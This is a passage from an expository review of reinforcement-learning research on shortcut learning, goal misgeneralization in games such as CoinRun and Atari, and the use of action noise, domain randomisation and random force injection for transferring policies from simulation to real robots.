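Suau ran similar tests in the other two grids. In Diversion, he compared the action probabilities for the top and bottom rows of each column. Agents that learned from raw action values, which makes the problem worse, were ignoring the row after 10,000 steps. In the T-Maze, agents trained the same way always took the upper path after green and the lower path after purple by the end of training. The theory requires these separate routes for the shortcut to work.

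The test measures whether a variable affects the agent's choices, not whether the network still represents it. The network's internal layers could still encode the colour without it influencing the output, in which case a little further training might quickly restore its use. But only the effect on choices matters for predicting what the agent will do on the ice.

### Moving the agent instead

Researchers can investigate the same question without access to the agent's network. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues used a T-maze with a wide corridor, where a patch of grass or sand at the start indicates which end holds the reward. They compared an agent with internal memory to one without. Both reached the correct end in at least 97% of ordinary runs, so the difference between them was not visible in their success rates. The agent without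 memory had learned to store the cue in its position by walking along one wall or the other.

The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall when it was partway along the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The agent without memory reached it 10.7% of the time after grass and 0.4% of the time after sand.

The agent without memory had no alternative, so its failure provides little evidence about whether agents forget information they could keep. The agent with memory could have relied on the nearest wall, as the T-Maze agents relied on their path, but it didn't. So a network doesn't always drop a variable that its policy makes redundant. Déletang and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, while the T-Maze agents had a fixed window of observations. The two experiments also differed in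 other aspects of training, and neither shows which difference led to the different results.

A forced detour can also mislead the tester by making the task impossible for any agent. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) addresses this by comparing the agent with others trained on different subsets of the observed variables. If every agent fails after the intervention, the new situation is probably too hard. If an agent that never saw the suspect variable succeeds, the original agent probably failed because it relied on that variable.

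One test used a taxi that delivers passengers in a five-by-five grid. A description of the passenger usually matched the destination, and the researchers scrambled the destination during training so that the taxi had to rely on the description. Their method examined 16 important states and flagged only the four drop-off points. It did not flag the states just before a pickup, when the destination doesn't matter yet.

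In a traffic grid, the agent had learned to drive whenever the car in front drove, and the method detected this problem when the other car ran a red light. The agent needs to see the other car to avoid hitting it, so removing that car from its observations would not have been a good solution. Gajcin and Dusparic trained a better agent partly by letting the other car run red lights, which supplied the missing cases. These tests show that the method can find a planted shortcut. The researchers call the work exploratory, and they still had to inspect the flagged situations by hand.

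### From toy worlds to larger ones

Grid worlds are good for isolating a cause because the experimenter knows every state, every variable the task requires and every way a shortcut can fail. Suau and colleagues could change the size of the replay memory or the noise while keeping everything else fixed, and they could inspect the network's response in each cell. They showed that two standard algorithms can lose a necessary variable even in tasks simple enough to solve by hand.

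These experiments don't establish how common policy confounding is. Suau and colleagues designed the three grids to expose it, and they say that its extent in more realistic settings is beyond the scope of their paper. Suau repeats the caution for his later experiments, which used the same three environments.

The grids are also a poor test of how much harm noise can do. Most slips in the T-Maze and the Key2Door corridor delay the agent by only a few steps, unlike slips in cliff walking, so a noise level that is safe in these two grids may not be safe elsewhere.

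Each grid has one obvious variable to test, whereas a video game or a robot's camera image contains thousands, many of which change together. To run the same kind of test there, an experimenter would first have to guess which part of the input the agent was using.

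## Experiments in video games and procedurally generated levels

An agent that plays a video game sees thousands of pixels, so researchers can rarely swap one variable and observe how the network responds, as they could in the T-Maze. They usually add noise or change the game instead, then compare scores. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2022. Studies from 2025 repeated parts of them with more algorithms and closer control over the training levels.

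### The Brute and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console that had no source of random numbers. In the original version, every game starts in the same state, and the same button presses always have the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this determinism. It stores a tree with a separate node for each complete history of actions and screens it has tried. Because results never vary, trying an action once at a node is enough to learn what it leads to. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

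Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to tell such memorisation apart from real skill. If the agent chooses $a_t$, the game executes

$$A_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma,\end{cases}$$

and they recommend $\varsigma = 0.25$. This is milder than it sounds. The game makes the draw at every frame, while agents usually choose a new action only every fourth frame. On average a new action starts about a third of a frame late, and the game misses it completely only once in 256 times. But exact replay becomes nearly impossible. A sequence with 20 changes of action comes out exactly on time in about 0.3% of attempts.

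The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

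Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score on every game, while DQN lost at most 11%. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially. This slightly understates the effect on a version of SARSA with hand-designed visual features, which lost nearly a fifth of its score on Asterix and on Space Invaders.

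Each agent in this comparison trained under the same conditions in which it was scored, so DQN's results show that it can learn to play the noisy game, but not how a policy learned without noise would cope with noise. A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing that. It compared two versions of an agent with an evolved neural network on 61 games. The version that memorised did much worse once the games contained mild noise. The version trained with random disturbances held up better under noise but scored lower in the deterministic games. These results suggest that noise both discourages memorisation and changes which policy is learned, though the lower score could also mean that noise made good policies harder to find.

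### Noise on a narrow ledge

Machado and colleagues weighed sticky actions against several alternatives that researchers were already using.

| Method | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Idle start | The agent does nothing for a random number of frames at the start | The rest of the game stays deterministic |
| Human start | The episode begins partway through a recorded human game | The rest stays deterministic, and the choice of starts can bias scores |
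| Uniform action noise | A random legal action sometimes replaces the agent's choice | It can spoil a policy that depends on precise moves |
| Random frame skip | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | The agent can't react until the action ends |

Methods like the Brute still do well with either kind of random start, since they can memorise a sequence of actions for each starting state. An idle start has no effect in Freeway.

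Their example of the danger of uniform noise is Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off. A random hop from a cube on the edge can be fatal, and the agent can avoid this only by staying away from the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can select "do nothing" while it is still in the air. The new command has another chance to take effect on each frame, so the old hop has only a 0.4% chance of persisting after four frames. The agent has to add this precaution, which it wouldn't need in the deterministic game, but it can keep its route.

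The same difference appears on the textbook cliff grid. Uniform noise above roughly 0.75% makes the edge route worse than the detour. With sticky actions, the edge route remains best even at 25%, because the action that repeats along the cliff is "right", which is the correct move there anyway. A repeated "up" at the start takes the agent away from the cliff, and a repeated "right" in the last column pushes it against the wall. Whether noise changes the best policy therefore depends on whether the errors it produces are dangerous, not just on the noise level.

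The drawback of such gentle noise is that it keeps the agent close to its usual path.

### Mazes that agents memorise despite noise

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether noise prevents overfitting, where an agent does well on its training levels but badly on new ones. In their mazes, two objects add 1 point each, two others subtract 1 point each, and a final object adds 0.1 and ends the episode. The best possible score is 2.1. An agent that does not finish within 200 steps loses a point. They trained the agents with A3C, an on-policy algorithm in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and update a shared network.

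In the simplest mazes, which are open rooms, the best agents scored 2.1 on their training levels, regardless of how many levels they trained on. On new levels, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

The researchers then made some of the training mazes impossible to learn by any general rule. In each of these mazes, every object's reward changed sign with probability one half and kept that sign whenever the maze came up again. An agent could do well only by memorising which objects were good in which maze. The best agents did this well enough to score 2.0 on 1,000 such mazes.

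Training with 25% sticky actions, random starting positions or both somewhat raised scores on new mazes. Agents still fit the random rewards in the open rooms almost perfectly, and serious overfitting remained in the harder mazes with obstacles and tunnels.

Adding noise after training did not reliably reveal the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that had trained without noise on only 10 mazes and failed in new ones. With 25% sticky actions in a training maze, it still collected everything of value by correcting each wrong step. It succeeded in one run even at 99% stickiness, but their version repeated the action that the agent had chosen one step earlier, so this amounted to little more than a one-step delay. A random starting position did expose this agent, which spent the whole episode stuck in a corner of a maze that it normally solved. Random starts did not expose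 another agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards, because it had learned to find its way from anywhere, even though it had also memorised which objects to collect.

### CoinRun with noisy actions

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) reported a more favourable result for noise. It introduced CoinRun, the platform game in which the coin lies at the right-hand end of the level. A program generates each level from a seed number, and the agent sees a small image centred on its character. The character has to get past pits and moving monsters, and any collision ends the level. Without extra noise, PPO had to train on thousands of levels before it did as well on new levels as on the training levels.

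| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved among new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 8,000 | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

They then fixed the number of training levels at 500 and compared ways to reduce the gap. Four came from supervised learning:

- an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights in the network;
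- dropout, which switches off random units during training (and can disturb the agent's behaviour as it gathers data, a problem that researchers later addressed with selective noise injection);
- data augmentation, which covers random rectangles of the image with random colours;
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

The other two made behaviour more random, one by adding noise to actions and the other by raising the entropy bonus above PPO's usual 0.01. All six helped, and these two helped most, by similar amounts.

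That ranking is less certain than the finding that noise helps. Agents learned more slowly with noise, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them for 512 million steps, twice as long as the agents with an L2 penalty. The dropout agents also trained for 512 million steps, so the comparison with them is fairer. Combining noise with the other methods brought little further benefit, and the researchers could not identify why. They expected noise to help less in games that are already highly random.

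### More paths or more levels

Both studies found that noise improved scores on new levels, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ on how much it helped. One possible explanation is that noise varies the paths an agent takes within a level but adds no new levels. It should then break habits that depend on following one path, but not habits that depend on something that is the same on every path through a level.

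The mazes with random rewards support the second half of this explanation. An object that is bad in maze 37 is bad however the agent reaches it. Slips and random starts can give the agent more experience of maze 37, but that experience never conflicts with what it has memorised about the maze. Results on ordinary mazes also support the explanation. Random starts vary the agent's path far more than sticky actions do, yet the two improved scores on new mazes by about the same amount. These agents probably lacked a variety of layouts, and adding layouts did solve the problem.

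The first half of the explanation is harder to confirm. In CoinRun, a short delay changes where the monsters are when the character arrives, and so when it has to jump. An agent that had learned the timing of 500 levels would keep mistiming its jumps under noise, and would do better to watch the monsters. In the mazes only the agent moves, so a slip usually takes it to a neighbouring square that it already knows. This would explain why noise had a larger effect in CoinRun, but Cobbe and colleagues did not examine which features their noisy agents had stopped using. A larger entropy bonus might also help for a reason unrelated to the variety of paths, by preventing the network from putting too much probability on one action.

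The experiments also differ in algorithm, network and type of noise. Uniform noise can push an agent off course in any direction, whereas sticky actions only prolong its previous action. A better test would apply both kinds of noise to the same game and vary the number of levels. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of levels but used only sticky actions and random starts, and Cobbe and colleagues always used 500 levels when they tested noise.

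### Timers and backgrounds

Features of the screen that are irrelevant to the task can identify a level, or a point within it, as well as the relevant ones can. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner, clouds and background textures.

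To check whether the timer area was informative, they trained an agent on the scoreboard alone. It reached a training reward of 5,000, the same as an agent trained on the whole screen. They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle and trained on the rest of the image. The average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, compared with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. Removing this one spurious feature therefore improved the reward on new levels by only about 10%.

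Action noise should make the timer a less reliable guide to the character's position, but not the background. The timer predicts position only if the character always moves at the same pace, so it is a case of policy confounding, like the clock in Watch the Time. The background scrolls as the character advances, so it matches the position on every path through a level. Song and colleagues did not try noise in Sonic, so this remains a prediction.

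Their mathematical model makes the point about backgrounds exact. Let $s$ be the true state and let the agent in level $\theta$ observe two transformed copies of it,

$$o=\begin{pmatrix}W_c\,s\\ W_\theta\,s\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first copy uses the same matrix $W_c$ in every level and represents useful features. The second uses a matrix $W_\theta$ that differs between levels and represents the background. Both preserve all the information in the state, in the sense that $W_c^\top W_c$ and $W_\theta^\top W_\theta$ are identity matrices. If the best action is $Ps$, then every policy of the form

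$$K_\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha P W_c^\top & (1-\alpha)P W_\theta^\top\end{pmatrix}$$

is optimal in level $\theta$, because $K_\alpha o=\alpha Ps+(1-\alpha)Ps=Ps$. With $\alpha=1$ the policy uses only the useful features and works in every level. With $\alpha=0$ it uses only the background, and its actions are wrong as soon as $W_\theta$ changes.

The two policies choose the same action in every possible state of the training level. Action noise can take the agent to unfamiliar states, but the background can mislead it only in another level. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the background. In simulations of the full problem, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of background variables. Adding or widening the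 policy's layers reduced the gap, even though the layers were linear and did not let the policy represent anything new.

### Atari agents that trained with sticky actions

Sticky actions at 25% have since become part of a standard protocol for Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested DQN, PPO and several newer algorithms on modified Atari games, after training the agents on the original games for 200 million frames with 25% sticky actions. Most of the modifications made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the modified game the cars stand still.

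The algorithms that learned from pixels were tested on 15 games with one modification each, and lost much of their score in most cases. Even the best of them, a distributed algorithm called IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 games. About 130 people, not selected for gaming skill, practised on an original game and were then tested on both versions. Their scores were higher on the modified version for 13 of the 15 games and clearly lower for only one, Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze.

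In Pong, an agent can pass the standard test while relying on the wrong feature. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents rely on the opponent's paddle. When a modification keeps that paddle still while the ball approaches the agent, the agent's performance drops. Sticky actions could not have prevented this reliance, because they disturb only the agent's own paddle and the opponent's paddle still follows the ball.

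Blüml and colleagues interpret the losses across all these games as evidence of shortcuts. The evidence is good for Pong, but a lower score in an easier game doesn't always indicate a shortcut. An agent that has never seen stationary cars might act badly because the image is unfamiliar. Agents that received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels were unaffected by changes of colour, as expected, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores. The study shows that agents can train with the recommended noise for 200 million frames and still be fragile, but not whether the noise had any benefit, because it didn't include agents trained without sticky actions.

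### Moving the coin

In standard CoinRun, the coin is at the end of every training and test level, so an agent that solves 98% of new levels may be ignoring the coin. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* generally did ignore it when the researchers moved it elsewhere, and adding noise to the agents' actions during training could not have prevented this.

An agent can collect a randomly placed coin without seeking it, because the coin is often in the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 standard levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent collected the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level it reached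 the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it with the coin in plain view behind it. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* also found that the agent was not seeking the coin, since making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made agents far less likely to run past it in the test levels, and randomising it in a larger share of levels reduced this behaviour further.

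It is surprising that moving the coin in only 2% of levels was enough, because ignoring the coin would have lost these agents very little reward. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 59% of the time, it misses it in 41% of the random levels, or about 0.8% of all training levels. These rare failures may have affected training for two reasons. First, an agent that misses the coin can spend the rest of the episode at the wrong end of the level, up to the limit of 1,000 steps, whereas a good agent finishes an ordinary level in 50 to 500. The failures therefore take up a larger share of the training steps than of the episodes. Second, the designer decides how often the coin moves, so the informative cases don't become rarer as the agent improves, whereas they did under action noise in Key2Door.

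Moving the coin also leaves the best behaviour in the original levels unchanged, because a policy that heads for the coin is optimal wherever the coin is, including at the end of the level. The designer doesn't have to accept a conservative policy, as they would with noise near a cliff or a wide range of friction values.

The size of the area in which the goal moves also matters. In a second experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a small area around that corner, agents still used the location as a guide, and they stopped only when the area was quite large. Presumably, when the area was small, heading for the corner still brought the mouse close enough to find the cheese most of the time.

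### Searching for informative levels

The original experiment tested no shares between 0 and 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of informative levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten in three grid-world tasks modelled on the earlier games. In the first, the cheese was usually in one corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent used keys to open chests, and most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The informative levels in the first two tasks had the cheese elsewhere. Those in the third had 10 keys and 3 chests.

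In the corner and chest tasks, agents trained with ordinary domain randomisation followed the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were informative. About 1% was enough in the dish task, and training for much longer lowered the necessary share slightly. So 2% is not a general threshold. In the language-model experiment by Yang and colleagues, the shortcut largely disappeared only when more than about 20% of cases contradicted it. They eliminated it without reducing accuracy by adding a reward that depended on whether each tool call was necessary. A designer can therefore raise the penalty for a mistake instead of making the informative cases more common.

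Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead searched for informative levels and trained on them more often. Their search measures the agent's regret in each level, which is the gap between its return and the best achievable return. Hu and colleagues minimise the worst case of this same gap. An agent that runs to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so the search keeps that level and gives it to the agent again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin $\eta$ of the lowest possible, the policy also falls at most $\eta$ short of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because a policy can ignore the true goal and still come within $\eta$ of the best average return if informative levels are rare enough.

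In the corner task, every version of the search worked when 1% of levels were informative. The strongest version created variations of the levels it kept and used the exact best return for each level, which a separate program calculated. It worked in all three tasks even when one level in 100,000 was informative.

Designers won't usually know the best return, though. When the same search estimated this return from the agent's highest past score, it did worse in the chest task than ordinary domain randomisation. Agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so their regret there looked smaller than it was. The search also depends on finding at least one informative level. When the training levels contained none, it succeeded only if its random edits could produce one.

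### What scores leave unknown

When an agent's score falls after a change to the game, this can show that the agent relied on something the change disturbed, but several habits can lead to the same score. In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin might be running to the right or heading for the wall at the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguished between these two habits by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going.

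The critic, the part of the network that estimates value, had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, just before passing through it, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. What the policy has learned therefore can't be safely inferred from the critic, or the reverse.

Maps of the pixels that influence a network can also mislead. In Pong, such maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is following the ball. Researchers had to hide or alter the opponent to discover that the agent depended on the opponent's paddle.

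Such tests require someone to guess which features to separate. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random place each time. They were then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so an agent that looked for yellow and one that looked for a line would have scored the same on every training level.

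## Robot trials of randomised physics and random forces

Researchers could move the coin in CoinRun to find out what the agents were pursuing. Such a controlled test is rarely possible with robots, because the real world differs from a simulator in many ways at once and the designer doesn't know all of them. Researchers mostly measure transfer instead, by training a policy in simulation, running it on the robot without further training, and counting how often it succeeds.

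In their November 2026 survey of 232 works on robot learning, He and Xu conclude that randomisation makes policies more robust but may make them conservative. They add that only matched comparisons, which change one ingredient at a time, can show how much each method contributes. Of the 185 claims about transfer that they graded, 145 came with a comparison that isolated what had transferred, but only 15 also reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replications.

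Lee's lecture notes from autumn 2026 recommend measuring the robot's important properties first, then randomising only what remains uncertain. Implausible combinations of settings can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a range containing the true value helps little if random draws almost never come near it. Ranges that are too wide make policies cautious, and the robot can still fail in the same ways as before. Trials on real robots since 2017 have shown both the benefits and the drawbacks of randomisation.

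### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues trained their puck-pushing policies entirely in simulation. They counted a run on the real arm as a success if the puck ended within 7 centimetres of a randomly placed target. They had done little to match the simulator to the arm, and the same commands moved the simulated and real joints along clearly different paths. Instead, they randomised the simulator's physics over very wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and the puck's friction coefficient varied from 0.1 to 5.

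They compared a policy with recurrent memory, a policy that received the last eight states and actions as extra input, and two policies that saw only the current state.

| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight steps as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

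Randomisation greatly improved the memoryless policy, from no successes in 10 runs to 8 in 12. The advantage of memory is less certain. It agrees with the theory, but the gap between 25 successes in 28 runs with memory and 8 in 12 without it could plausibly be due to chance. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers reduced the puck's friction by attaching a packet of crisps to the bottom.

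They then trained recurrent policies with one source of randomness missing and tested them on the arm.

| Missing from training | Success on the real arm | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Variation in the arm's masses | 64% | 22 |
| Variation in puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Variation in the time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Observation noise | 25% | 12 |

Holding friction fixed nearly halved the success rate, and a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The two biggest drops, however, came from removing randomness that changed at every step. One reason is that the real arm has delays and noisy sensors, so the policy needed practice with them. Another possible reason is that when a disturbance keeps changing, the policy cannot identify it early in the episode and then plan around it, so it has to keep reacting to what it observes.

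### Random forces instead of random parameters

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tested whether randomness at every step is enough on its own. Their method, random force injection, leaves the simulator's physical parameters at their baseline values and adds random forces to its equations of motion:

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v) = \tau + f_{\text{ext}} + f_r$$

Here $q$ and $v$ are the positions and velocities of the moving parts, $M$ describes their masses, and $c$ collects gravity and similar effects. The right side contains the motor torques $\tau$, external forces such as contact, and the random force $f_r$. The simulator draws $f_r$ afresh at each step from a range centred on zero. The method resembles action noise in a grid world.

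The researchers compared this with parameter randomisation on three tasks for a real arm. In reaching, the arm had to bring its tip within 1 centimetre of a point above the table. In pushing, it had to move a puck to within 3 centimetres of a target. In sliding, it had to tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target without falling off. They made 469 real runs in total, seven for each combination of method and goal. The figures for reaching and pushing therefore rest on 21 runs each, and those for sliding on only seven. These are the results for policies without memory:

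| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding: goal reached | Sliding: object dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Random forces gave the highest success rates, although Valassakis and colleagues name no clear winner because the method didn't always earn the highest return. The pushing result also reflects more than transfer, because random parameters made the task harder to learn. In simulations randomised as in training, the policy trained with random parameters succeeded only 55% of the time, while the one trained with random forces always succeeded.

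Valassakis and colleagues found that adding sensor noise and delays to the random forces cut success at pushing with a real robot from 81% to 38%. They suspect that their randomisation ranges needed more tuning. Peng and colleagues, however, lost most of their success when they left such randomness out. Whether a source of randomness helps evidently depends on its size and on what else the designer randomises.

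The sliding task shows conservative behaviour most clearly. The policy trained with random parameters neither dropped the object nor reached the goal. The policy trained with random forces reached the goal once in seven runs and dropped the object four times. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point and dropping the object loses $c$ points. The random-force policy then averages $(1-4c)/7$ points per run and the random-parameter policy averages zero, so the random-force policy is better only if $c < 1/4$. Seven runs give only a rough estimate, but the random-parameter policy could easily be the better choice for a fragile object.

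### Days of tuning

Random force injection also took much less work than parameter randomisation. Parameter randomisation had 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task. The researchers guessed a range for each, ran a simple hand-written controller on the robot and in simulation, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. After training, they allowed themselves up to two more rounds of adjustment. Some combinations of parameters broke the simulation, and the effect of each parameter depended on the values of the others. The whole process took several days. Random force injection had only 7 to 13 ranges to set, which took a few hours, and needed no adjustment after training.

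The researchers limited the tuning to find out what each method achieves with modest effort, so their results don't show how well parameter randomisation could perform with unlimited tuning or with methods that now set its ranges automatically.

### Why memory didn't help

In the same study, policies with recurrent memory mostly did worse than those without it. For reaching with random forces, the success rate on the arm was 86% without memory and 10% with it. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the episodes, which lasted 6 to 8 seconds, were too short for the policy to work out the physics.

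Short episodes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues trained their successful recurrent policy on episodes of about 4 seconds. Their policy did make more decisions per episode, about 100 compared with 60 to 80. They also trained on about 100 million samples and gave the simulator's true physical settings to the value network, which is used only during training. Either choice may have helped the policy learn to use its memory.

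The failures also differed between tasks. In pushing, the recurrent policies trained with any form of randomisation succeeded in only a third of their simulated runs, so they had not learned the task well. In reaching, recurrent policies succeeded at least 99% of the time in simulation but at most 29% of the time on the arm, so what they had learned didn't transfer.

Valassakis and colleagues also tried two methods that explicitly estimate the physics from recent movements. One had errors of 11% to 13% of the range of values it predicted. The other produced similar internal descriptions for three very different sets of physical parameters. Different combinations of mass, friction and motor strength can produce the same movement, so a short history may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

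### A wrong mass acts like an extra force

An argument in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how random forces can substitute for random parameters. Suppose a block has a mass of 2 kilograms in a simulator but 2.5 kilograms in reality. A push of 10 newtons accelerates the real block at 4 metres per second squared. The simulated block would accelerate at the same rate if an extra force of 2 newtons opposed the push, leaving a net force of 8 newtons on 2 kilograms.

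The same rearrangement works for a whole robot. If a subscript 0 marks the terms of the nominal simulator, the equation of motion with altered parameters $\xi$ becomes

$$M_0(q)\,\dot v + c_0(q,v) = \tau + f_{\text{ext},0} + \tau_\xi(s).$$

Here the random force $f_r$ is replaced by $\tau_\xi(s)$, an extra torque that reproduces the full effect of the altered parameters when the robot is in state $s$. Randomising the parameters therefore amounts to drawing a new function $\tau_\xi$ for each episode.

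Parameter randomisation can produce only the dynamics that the simulator's equations allow. If the simulator doesn't model the friction inside a gearbox, no parameter setting will reproduce it. Random forces don't have this restriction, but they don't depend on the robot's state. A heavy leg resists acceleration in the same way throughout an episode, while a random force that changes at every step gives a policy nothing consistent to adapt to.

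Cha and colleagues combined the advantages of both by computing the extra torque with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They never train this network but draw its weights at random at the start of each episode, which exposes the policy to many arbitrary disturbances, each consistent within its episode.

The researchers tested the idea on a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. Policies trained with random parameters, random forces or random torque networks all walked on the laboratory floor. The researchers then fitted heavier feet, added batteries to the body and placed the robot on a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. They tried policies from three training runs for each method. All three policies trained with random parameters fell, the three trained with random forces had mixed results, and all three trained with torque networks succeeded.

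In this study, random parameters beat random forces in simulations that varied the parameters within their training ranges. Policies trained on random parameters completed 94% of episodes, and those trained on random forces completed 82%. This test favoured random parameters because those policies had trained on exactly these variations. The soft mat gave them no such advantage, because the parameters the designers chose to vary didn't include its softness.

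### The measured cost of wide ranges

Cha and colleagues also measured how the width of the ranges affects a policy trained with random parameters. They varied most of the ranges together, including these:

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each part, relative to nominal | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
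| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

Widening the ranges beyond the reference setting increased the error in forward speed by about a third. Sideways and turning movements hardly changed. Since the ranges varied together, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

These errors appear to come from simulation, because the reference figure is identical to one that Cha and colleagues report for a simulated test at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. That test used a different simulator from the one used in training. Changing simulators creates a small reality gap, and the narrow ranges may have done worst because they did not cover it. If wider ranges only made policies more cautious, the narrow ranges should have produced the lowest error under nominal conditions. The best width covers the mismatch without adding much variation that the robot will never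 encounter.

Earlier studies of four-legged robots had found similar drawbacks. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained controllers for a small robot called Minitaur with and without randomisation, which combined random physical parameters with random pushes. They tested the controllers in simulations that set each parameter to ten values across its range. The returns of the randomised controllers varied less from test to test but were lower on average.

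Training across a range lowered the average return within that range because the tests were milder than the training. Each test changed one parameter and left the others at their defaults, while training changed them all together and added pushes. The caution that the controllers learned from these harsher conditions was useful on the real robot, where randomisation narrowed the gap between simulated and real returns. The best group of controllers used both randomisation and a small set of observations. In all nine of their real runs, the robot trotted more than 3 metres without falling.

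In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) found that their larger four-legged robot, a Laikago, could trot without dynamics randomisation and that randomisation reduced its top speed. On hardware, it reached 1.1 metres per second with a policy trained without randomisation and 0.9 with a randomised one, a drop of 18%. The speeds were the same in simulation.

Randomisation doesn't always reduce performance. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without it performed about equally well in simulation, though the randomised ones were slightly faster. Randomising the strength of the motor controllers had no clear benefit on the real robot. But starting episodes with the robot already moving in random ways was especially useful, because agents then discovered how to ride forwards almost immediately.

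### When a robot needs randomisation

Xie and colleagues call dynamics randomisation "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. An earlier project with the same type of robot had failed to transfer policies directly and needed further adaptation on the hardware. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two of their design choices, using motors that responded softly to position errors and giving the policy an estimate of the body's velocity.

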